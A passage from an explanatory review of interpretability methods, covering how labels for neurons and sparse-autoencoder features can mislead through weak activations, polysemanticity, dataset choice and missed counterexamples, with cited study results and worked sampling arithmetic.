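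These figures may exaggerate the importance of weak activations. The formula treats helpful and harmful changes the same, so small random changes on thousands of images add up instead of cancelling out. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any constant amount that it adds to every image. If later layers rely on that constant, removing it does damage unrelated to what the neuron distinguishes.

Oikarinen and Weng propose a type of label that tries to cover the whole range:

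predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1 | image) + w₂ × P(concept 2 | image) + …

The weights come from fitting this formula to activations of every strength, with at most ten concepts per neuron. For one neuron, the label begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This neuron's strongest activations come from scenes with snow and skiing, but its weaker ones come from dog-like animals. An explainer shown only the top images would miss the animals. Another neuron responds mostly to birds at every activation level, but the type of bird varies with the level.

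Examples from the middle of the range can also expose a shortcut a model has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify white shapes as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network learned to use position as well as shape, but the six images with the highest scores for "square" were large squares with no sign of a preference for the left.

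The researchers then drew six images at random from those with a score near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The bias is visible here because shape and position often have opposite effects on the score. Accuracy would not have revealed the bias, since this amount of bias in the training images had improved accuracy on test images where shape and position were unrelated.

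Six images are a very small sample, but O'Mahony and colleagues also applied the idea to two standard image collections, CelebA and Waterbirds. Retraining on images from the middle of the range made the models rely less on misleading cues. These experiments concern output neurons, whose activation is the score for a class, so a value near zero means the model is undecided. A weak activation in a hidden neuron doesn't mean this, so its middle range may be less revealing.

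### What Bricken and colleagues found low in the range

For SAE features, the best evidence on weak activations comes from cases where a program can check the label on millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues displayed examples from several levels of each feature's activation range and studied a few features in more detail. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

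Even the weakest activations are related to the label "Arabic script", because Arabic makes up 25% of these examples, about 190 times its share of the training data. But someone who read only a few of them at random would mostly see text in other scripts, and might reject the label.

Bricken and colleagues think the large activations matter most, because they change the model's predictions more. They therefore also weight each example by its activation. A match rate calculated this way is

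weighted match rate = total activation on inputs that fit the label / total activation on all inputs

The invented unit labeled "volcanoes" had an ordinary match rate of 57%, but its weighted match rate is 82% because the four eruption sentences account for 34.4 of the total activation of 42.0. For the Arabic feature, most of the total activation comes from Arabic text. Weighting by activation is a compromise between ignoring weak activations and counting them as much as strong ones, but it will still hide a response that is both rare and weak.

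Some apparent errors at low activations may be caused by the test used to find them. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, which are long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, while many weaker examples failed an automatic test for DNA. But that test missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, so some of the weaker examples that failed may have been DNA.

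### Removing the weakest activations

The strongest recent case for ignoring weak activations comes from Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, who studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In such a model, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

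In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. On each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly activated of these and set the other 92.2% to zero, without changing the shared expert. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where they are strongly negative. They think the model depends more on stronger activations and that people can describe these more precisely.

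"Strong" means different things in the two results. The experiment ranked neurons against one another on each token, whereas the percentiles rank each neuron's activations against its own other activations. Keeping 7.8% of the activations means that the average neuron is kept on 7.8% of the tokens that reach it, but one neuron might be kept on half of them and another on almost none. A neuron with a small range, like unit B in the table above, could be dropped even on the token where it activates most.

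*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning all their neurons work on every token. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed.

Dense models needed a much larger share than Goodfire's 7.8%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to ignore weak activations in very large models. But the number of neurons needed rose:

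| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number rises even though the share falls. The share matters for labelling, because it indicates how much of a typical neuron's range someone can leave out. To explain the model's response to a single token, someone would have to consider all the neurons in the count, and 286,000 is far too many to read.

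inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's figure. Counting the shared expert, all of whose neurons Goodfire kept, the model retained about 18% of its active neurons. That overstates what it needs, though. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared expert's neurons together with the others, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. So the correction is real but fairly modest, and this model still needs a smaller share than the dense Gemma models.

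### How the router makes neurons look selective

The same study raises a different problem for labels in mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If the router has already sorted the tokens, even a neuron that distinguishes very little will have top examples that resemble each other.

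Suppose numerals make up 1% of all tokens but 60% of those that reach one expert. If a neuron in that expert activated at random, about 60% of its top examples would be numerals, and an explainer might label it "numerals". That percentage is 60 times the share of numerals among all tokens, but no higher than their share among the tokens the neuron receives.

inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method that puts similar vectors together. Neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so in those models much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The study did not run this check on the model that Goodfire used. There, the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the effect could be much smaller.

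A label that reflects how the router assigns tokens may still be useful. A neuron contributes nothing on tokens that never reach it, so "numerals" could correctly describe when it contributes. But the label would attribute the router's selectivity to the neuron, and wouldn't show which numerals activate the neuron most. Comparing the top examples with a random sample of the tokens that reached the same expert would distinguish the neuron's selectivity from the router's.

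### Whether the effect is concentrated in strong activations

The argument for ignoring weak activations holds only if strong activations have most of the effect, average loss captures the effects that matter, and weak activations have roughly the same content as strong ones.

Tigges and colleagues seem to contradict Oikarinen and Weng, who found the effect spread widely across a neuron's activation range. Tigges and colleagues studied a language model, while Oikarinen and Weng studied an image classifier, which may explain part of the difference. Oikarinen and Weng also removed one neuron at a time and added up the sizes of the changes, while Tigges and colleagues removed thousands of weak activations together.

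The vectors that neurons add can cancel or reinforce each other, so the combined effect of many weak activations depends on their directions. Suppose that 320 strong neurons each add a vector of length 2, and 3,776 weak neurons each add one of length 0.1. If all the vectors point in unrelated directions, the strong ones have a combined length of about 2 × √320 = 36 and the weak ones about 0.1 × √3,776 = 6. If the weak vectors all point the same way, their combined length is 378, far more than that of the strong ones. Removing neurons one at a time can't show which case is closer to the truth. Loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations together, which is good evidence that their combined effect is usually small in that model.

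There is also a simpler reason to expect strong activations to matter more. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the next-token scores is very nearly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that for larger models this is only a plausible conjecture, except for sufficiently small activations. In their own model, the Arabic feature also improved predictions of Arabic text at activations about half as high as the strongest ones, though by less, so weaker activations aren't negligible, at least in the upper half of the range.

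In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. This shows that the effect is concentrated in a few neurons on that task, but not that it depends on their strong activations. Those neurons could be acting through moderate activations, as unit C does in the table.

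Even if the premise is true, it supports reading many more examples than the top few. If a neuron is run on a million tokens, 30,000 of them have activations above its 97th percentile, and a list of the top 20 includes only one in 1,500 of those. The lava cake recipes could all be among the other 29,980, and Goodfire's results imply that they would matter there. The findings are therefore a reason to sample fairly from all the strong activations, which few explainers do.

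### Whether average loss captures what matters

A 2.9% rise in average loss can hide a large error on a few tokens. A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If that rise is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%, which would be hard to notice. But the average would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens were unaffected and the loss on the last one rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Weak activations could therefore be essential in rare situations even when the rise in average loss is small.

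*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) shows that models with similar losses can be damaged in different ways. A pre-activation is the weighted sum a neuron computes before applying its activation function. In many models, this function turns a negative sum into a small negative number instead of zero. The paper reports that setting only the negative sums to zero, in a small set of neurons, badly damaged performance on two tests of grammar.

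The researchers then did the same to many more neurons outside that set, using enough of them to worsen the model's average predictions by the same amount. This time grammar was largely unaffected, but other abilities suffered more than in the first experiment. A model with damaged grammar and one with different problems therefore looked the same on average. Goodfire ranked activations differently, so its experiment did not necessarily damage grammar. But Tigges and colleagues have a section on restoring reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, which suggests that the cut affected reasoning more than the 2.9% figure implies.

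A small rise in loss can also take a lot of computing power to undo. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Raising the loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are increases of 0.5.

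The same conversion can be tried on Goodfire's figure. Suppose that loss falls with training compute C according to

loss = a × C^(−k)

A rise of 2.9% then corresponds to multiplying C by 1.029^(−1/k). With k = 0.05, this factor is 0.56, as if the model had lost 44% of its training compute. With k = 0.1, the loss is 25%. The result depends too much on k for either number to serve as an estimate for Qwen. In a reply to Bushnaq, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda agrees with the general point but warns that the right curve is usually hard to find.

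Average loss is therefore a reasonable first test of whether weak activations matter to a model's ordinary predictions, but a poor test of whether they matter to a specific ability or to rare behaviour, such as a response to a dangerous request. Testing those requires removing the weak activations and measuring the ability or behaviour directly.

### Whether weak content resembles strong content

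Leaving out weak activations does less harm to a label if they have the same theme as strong ones. Cammarata thinks they usually do, though their connection to the theme is looser. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. One for the Titanic activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In Cammarata's experience, weaker activations tend to show that a neuron responds to more related things, more than they make the neuron incomprehensible.

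Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but says that the figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged on strong activations.

Image models provide some counterexamples. Windmills and closets have no obvious connection, and neither do snow and dog-like animals, though one neuron labeled for snow responds weakly to them. Dogs pull sleds, and "sled" is one of the concepts in that neuron's label, which may explain the second case. But this also shows how easily someone can find a connection after seeing both themes. A stricter test would give a judge a unit's weak examples and the strong themes of several units, and ask which theme matches the weak examples. If weak examples are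 related to the strong ones, the judge should choose correctly much more often than chance.

Some inputs that look unrelated may be linked by the text that follows them. Cammarata found that the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". An automated tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Comparing weak and strong activations by their input text alone can therefore make a unit look more mixed than it is.

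The Arabic feature's weakest activations include some Arabic script and a great deal of other text. The proportion changes with activation strength, so a label is more informative if it gives the activation level it applies to. For this feature, "Arabic script" is right 98% of the time above an activation of 5 and 25% of the time just above zero.

If Cammarata's description is correct, "the Titanic" would be a good label for that neuron's strong activations but too narrow for its weak ones. "Sea voyages and steam technology" would cover more of the range but lose what makes the neuron distinctive. A label such as "the Titanic, and more weakly other voyages and steam engines" would cover the weaker activations and still identify the neuron's strongest response, but an explainer can write it only after reading examples below the top ones.

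## Several meanings in one unit

The label "the Titanic, and more weakly other voyages and steam engines" describes a neuron that responds to related inputs. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to inputs with no obvious connection. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a label could cover all four only by listing them. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic units are.

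Labels go wrong most easily when one of a unit's responses is both rare and unrelated to the rest, since a reader probably won't see it in the sample and can't guess it from the other examples. Some polysemantic units respond to each of their topics about equally often, as the invented unit for tennis and mortgages does, so almost any fair sample reveals both topics. A minority response that is only a variation on the main theme doesn't make a unit polysemantic.

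Polysemanticity is also different from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition forces some neurons to correspond to more than one feature. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a network with enough neurons for every feature might still combine two features in one neuron.

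### When two responses count as unrelated

Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but the first and last inputs have nothing in common, since one is a matter of spelling and the other of meaning. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, compares it to a tree branch sprouting smaller branches, and thinks it explains most of the polysemanticity that remains in modern models.

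Whether this neuron has one meaning or several depends on why someone is asking. Its history suggests that the network didn't combine the responses arbitrarily, which is encouraging for research into how networks organise what they learn. But someone told only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't predict that it responds to "do it yourself", so a useful label has to mention both.

Researchers also risk inventing such histories afterwards, because a few intermediate steps can link almost any two things. They can test a history using copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If Cammarata's account of this neuron is right, the response to "diy" should appear in earlier copies than the response to "do it yourself".

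The count also depends on how finely one divides concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. The small network's neuron could count as having one meaning or a dozen. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about language models, and add that responses that look unrelated may turn out to have something in common once researchers understand what the neuron does with them.

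### How sampling hides a minority response

If a minority response makes up a share q of a unit's active inputs, the chance that n random draws from those inputs all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

| Share of active inputs | Missed by 20 draws | Missed by 40 draws | Missed by 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.01% | Almost never |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
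| 1% | 82% | 67% | 37% |

An explainer that sees only one example of a second meaning may dismiss it as noise. If three examples are needed to suggest the second meaning, and that meaning makes up 5% of the texts being sampled, 20 draws will include at least three examples only 8% of the time. A 95% chance requires 124 draws.

A minority response, like the one to lava cake, never appears among the top examples if it is weaker than all of them, and using more data doesn't help. If 500 texts produce a main response stronger than the minority response's peak, ten times as much text would contain about 5,000 of them, and a reader would have to go ten times as far down the list to reach the minority response.

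Conversely, if the rare 5% have the strongest activations, the top 20 examples may all come from that group, and the label will describe it as though it were everything the unit responds to.

### When the label changes with the dataset

A response that is rare in one collection of text can be the main one in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, were the first to show clearly how this can affect a label. BERT, a language model from Google, adds a marker to the start of each text, and people often use the marker's final vector of 768 numbers as a summary of the whole text. The researchers treated each number as a neuron, although these are not the feed-forward neurons described earlier.

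They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. The top sentences for neuron 221 shared a clear theme in each of these three collections, but a different one each time:

| Collection | Sentences | Theme of the top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
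| Quora questions | 164,246 | The meaning of a song |
| Question-answering passages | 58,645 | Historical events, with the date first |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking out an object |

To find out how common such themes were, pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were reading top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples came from neurons and others from random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers.

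| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions had themes among their top examples as often as neurons did, while random sentences had them only 14% of the time. In this model, finding a theme among a neuron's top examples was therefore almost no evidence that the neuron was special.

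Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a topic in common. To test this, they compared two histograms for each direction, one of how similar the top sentences were to their nearest neighbours (h₁) and one of how similar they were to each other (h₂). The overlap between the two is

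L = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂)

with both sums running over the bars of the histograms. It averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but both values are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so this may be only part of the explanation.

Another cause is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The sentences at the far end of one direction are therefore close to each other within each collection but have little in common with those from other collections. The last cause is variation among the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per set while another found 1.6.

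The 1% of Quora sentences most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these sentences, and even when they removed the most distant 10%.

The study did find stable associations between some of BERT's neurons and particular words, but only by using the whole range of activations. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This would happen by chance in 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. It happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections, where chance alone would almost never produce it.

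The annotated sample was small, with five to eight neuron sets from each collection, and the researchers looked only informally at earlier layers. We can't tell from the figures how often a feed-forward neuron's label would change, but they justify repeating the labelling on a second collection. Each collection needs its own list of top examples, because the one with stronger activations could fill a joint list.

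After Goodfire published its results on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's choice of texts matters a great deal, because a major reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters proposes testing on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, odd strings known to disturb models, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

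The post reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that labels fail on these texts. But the sampling arithmetic supports the concern. If a unit has a second response only to jailbreaks and the dataset contains no jailbreaks, q is zero and that response won't appear in a sample of any size.

### Writing several labels for one unit

Asking an explainer for a single label can hide a unit's less common response even when the sample includes it, because the explainer may ignore that response or choose a label vague enough to cover everything. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the texts that activate a unit into groups and labels each group separately.

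PRISM ranks texts of 512 tokens by a unit's average activation and takes 1,000, evenly spaced through the top 1%. Another model turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method sorts the vectors into five groups. A language model then reads the 20 texts with the highest average activation in each group and writes a label. PRISM gave five very different labels to one neuron that earlier researchers had called "possibly monosemantic".

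To test a label, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then compare how strongly the unit activates on those texts and on 1,000 random ones. The score is the chance that a text written to fit the label activates the unit more strongly than a random text does, so a useless label should score about 0.5.

| Units | PRISM, best of five labels | PRISM, average of five labels | Best single-label method |
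|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The best-label column favors PRISM because it uses the best of five labels, while the other methods produce only one. With only ten texts per label, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five useless labels would average about 0.61. PRISM's scores for neurons are clearly higher than that, which suggests that at least one of the five labels was usually informative, but its scores for SAE features are not clearly higher. On average, PRISM's labels did about as well as the best single label for GPT-2 XL and worse for the other three sets of units.

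SAE features may have stood to benefit less, since the Gemma features' five labels were the most alike. Ranking texts by average activation could also have hurt them. A text where a feature has an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the other 511 averages 0.02, so it would rank below a text where the feature is at 0.1 throughout.

Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. When Kopf and colleagues used more groups, the best label improved but the average label got worse, because some groups split a single pattern. They acknowledge that a fixed number of groups can't guarantee that the labels cover everything important. Grouping texts by subject may also be wrong for some units. A unit that detects spelling mistakes could get five labels about the subjects of the misspelled texts.

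*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups candidate explanations instead of texts. A language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a long draft explanation that includes every plausible cue. The method then splits the draft into single conditions, such as one particular use of a preposition, and sorts these into groups. A model revises each group's explanation over several rounds, using a score for how well the previous version predicted the neuron's activations.

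The revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. This shows the value of feedback, but it is little evidence for the value of having several labels, because the version without revision used the same groups. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about 5 groups each, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had 2 to 2.5. The number of groups is the number of distinct ideas in a draft, so a wordier draft could raise it without any change in the neuron. Liu and colleagues note that their results may depend on how varied the examples are.

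Both methods can separate only the meanings that appear among the strong activations. If a unit's top 1% began at an activation of 5, the sample would exclude the lava cake recipe at 4.1, however many groups PRISM used. PRISM's thousand texts would almost certainly include a response that made up 5% of the top 1%, which is an improvement on a list of 20. But those 50 or so texts might still fall into a larger group and not affect its label.

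### Reading both signs of a gated neuron

PRISM also labels only positive activations, which leaves out half the range of a gated neuron. In the common type called SwiGLU, the neuron combines its two weighted sums, g (the gate) and u, as

activation = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

When g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g. When g is negative, Swish(g) is negative too, but never below about −0.28. The two sums can therefore produce four kinds of activation:

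| g | u | Swish(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1.5 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.82 |
| −1.5 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.82 |

Sorting by activation puts the first row at the top of the list and the second at the bottom. The last two rows fall in the middle, and the last row is easy to mistake for a weak version of the first.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows a neuron's strongest examples separately for each of the four sign combinations of the gate and u. Gerstner and Schütze used it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". When the gate and u were both positive, they found no obvious pattern. In the most common case, with the gate positive and u negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

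The neuron's connection to "again" became clear only when both sums were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The strongest of these activations often came where "again" was the next word or could plausibly have been, for example just after "once". Gerstner and Schütze point out that a tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this connection. This one neuron was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

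The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe also promotes "John" through negative activations. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its vector in reverse. Someone who looked only at its positive activations would miss the cases where it has most of its effect. Its automated description, from the work of Choi and colleagues, covers the inputs that activate the neuron and doesn't mention "John".

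### How many meanings a neuron has

In 2023 most evidence suggested that neurons were mixtures of several meanings. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project, said it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

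Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Because the estimate counts poles separately, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If the two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would have two jobs in all.

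Cammarata calls these audits preliminary. The figures depend on the threshold for weak activations, the neuron's depth in the network, and what counts as one thing, such as whether related idioms in two languages belong together. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Tigges and colleagues count modes, which are groups of situations where a neuron plays the same part in the model's computation. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

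Shone and Dunlap instead count how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time. This happened in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The figure can be that low even if many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to two kinds but contributes the same name each time.

The newer results don't directly contradict the older ones, because a neuron can look like a mixture to someone reading its inputs and still have a single effect. The models also differ, and Cammarata attributes some of the change to better architectures. The last layer of an early image model had almost no interpretable neurons, but after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. So it is plausible that neurons in recent models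 really are easier to understand, but no one has yet applied the old and new measures to the same set of neurons.

Like a list of top examples, a count weighted by effect gives little weight to rare responses, which is a weakness for labelling. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. "Colorado" may summarize the neuron's usual behavior well, but someone using it to find mentions of the state would also get texts about tornadoes elsewhere. If the tornado texts made up 1% of the neuron's strong activations, an explainer reading 20 of those activations at random would see none of the tornado texts 82% of the time.

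## Inputs that fit the label but leave the unit silent

Someone who read enough of the inputs that activate the "Colorado" neuron would eventually find the ones about tornadoes. A label that is too broad is harder to catch, because the inputs that contradict it leave the unit silent. Most inputs that leave the unit silent don't expose the error, because they don't fit the label.

### Choosing silent inputs that matter

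In the earlier collection of a million passages, the label fits 2% of them, and the unit is active on just under 5% of that 2%. Among 100 random passages, about two would fit the label and leave the unit silent. Among 100 passages chosen because they fit the label, about 95 would. In general,

counterexamples per random input = P(label fits) × (1 − sensitivity)

counterexamples per input that fits the label = 1 − sensitivity

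Choosing passages that fit the label therefore yields 1 / P(label fits) times as many counterexamples per passage read, which is 50 times as many here. The factor doesn't depend on the sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 95%, 100 fitting passages would still yield about five counterexamples, while a researcher would have to read about 1,000 random passages to find one. The advantage disappears for a label like "English prose", because nearly every random passage fits it.

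The chosen passages also give a usable estimate of the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 5%, the standard error with 100 chosen passages is about 2 percentage points. If the 100 passages were random instead, only about two would fit the label and count toward the estimate.

One hard negative can be strong evidence about which of two labels is right. Suppose a unit that responded to volcanoes in general would still miss one volcano text in ten. The unit then has a 10% chance of staying silent on a text about a dormant volcano if the right label is "volcanoes", and a nearly 100% chance if it is "erupting volcanoes". Its silence therefore favors the narrower label by about ten to one. Silence on two such texts favors it by about 100 to one, if the misses are independent. The unit would almost certainly stay silent on committee minutes under either label, so silence there favors neither.

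Researchers can get inputs that fit a label by having a language model search a dataset or write new texts. Searching returns natural text but is slow when the topic is rare. Writing new texts is faster, but they may differ from the activating ones in some unintended way, and then the unit's silence doesn't show that the label is wrong.

### How often features miss texts like their active ones

Tian and colleagues used the label-free method described earlier to measure how reliably SAE features respond. A language model is given 15 snippets that activate a feature and writes ten new texts like them. Ten of the snippets are top-activating examples, and the other five are sampled, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each snippet includes the active token and the 10 tokens on either side. The researchers prompted the model to vary the new texts only in the ways the examples vary.

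Their most detailed test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their conditions for inclusion. Most of the 2,061 had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (1.7%) with 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature is sensitive.

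With only ten texts per feature, chance could account for some of the 82. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would still activate on five or fewer of their ten texts. Practically none would activate on two or fewer, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

A more serious worry is that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, Tian and colleagues used features with high interpretability scores. They had people compare a new text with several that activated the feature, without telling them where the new text came from. It could be another activating text, a text written for an unrelated feature, or a text the method had produced that failed to activate the feature.

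| Origin of the new text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another active text | 24 | 83% rated "indistinguishable" |
| Written for this feature, but silent | 62 | 79% rated "indistinguishable" |
| Written for an unrelated feature | 16 | All rated "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

With so few texts, the gap of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so the silent texts could be as good as the active ones or noticeably worse. Still, only one of the 62 looked unrelated to its feature, so bad writing probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Copying doesn't seem to have inflated the successes. A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with an active one 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two active texts of the same feature.

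Some failures came from the method. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and features activated less often on these texts. Eight well-scored features had a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues think three of these zeros may have occurred because the new texts began with the activating words.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven types of SAE they tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of large SAEs. The decline remained after they reweighted the features so that wide and narrow SAEs had the same mix of common and rare ones.

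### The features that the study left out

To keep their test fair, Tian and colleagues used only features that met two conditions. A feature had to be active in at least 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. It also had to activate on at least 90% of its snippets after they were shortened, which excluded features that depend on words further back. Together these conditions removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million.

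The second condition is justified because a feature that is silent on a shortened copy of its own top example may be silent on a new text of the same length only because the text is too short. But across 112 smaller SAEs, the condition removed about 36% of features and raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. That increase is about twice the difference between the narrowest and widest of the larger SAEs.

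So the figure of 82 in 1,347 describes fairly common features with nearby triggers. The rate among all the features in a million-feature SAE could be much higher, although some of the excluded features would probably do well on longer texts. The evidence for the decline with width is stronger. The filter removed more features from wide SAEs, so if it removes unreliable features, it should have made the decline look smaller than it is. Tian and colleagues also found the trend with other cut-offs.

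For the features that did qualify, the study partly supports reading active inputs. About 94% of the well-scored ones were active on more than half of the texts written to resemble their active inputs. This shows that the features respond consistently, but it doesn't show that their labels are right. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues suspect, from reading samples, that the labels were sometimes too general, and the active texts evidently contained details that the labels left out.

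### Feature absorption

Some features stay inactive on inputs that fit their labels because of the way SAEs are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter, because a program can check such a label on every word in a model's vocabulary.

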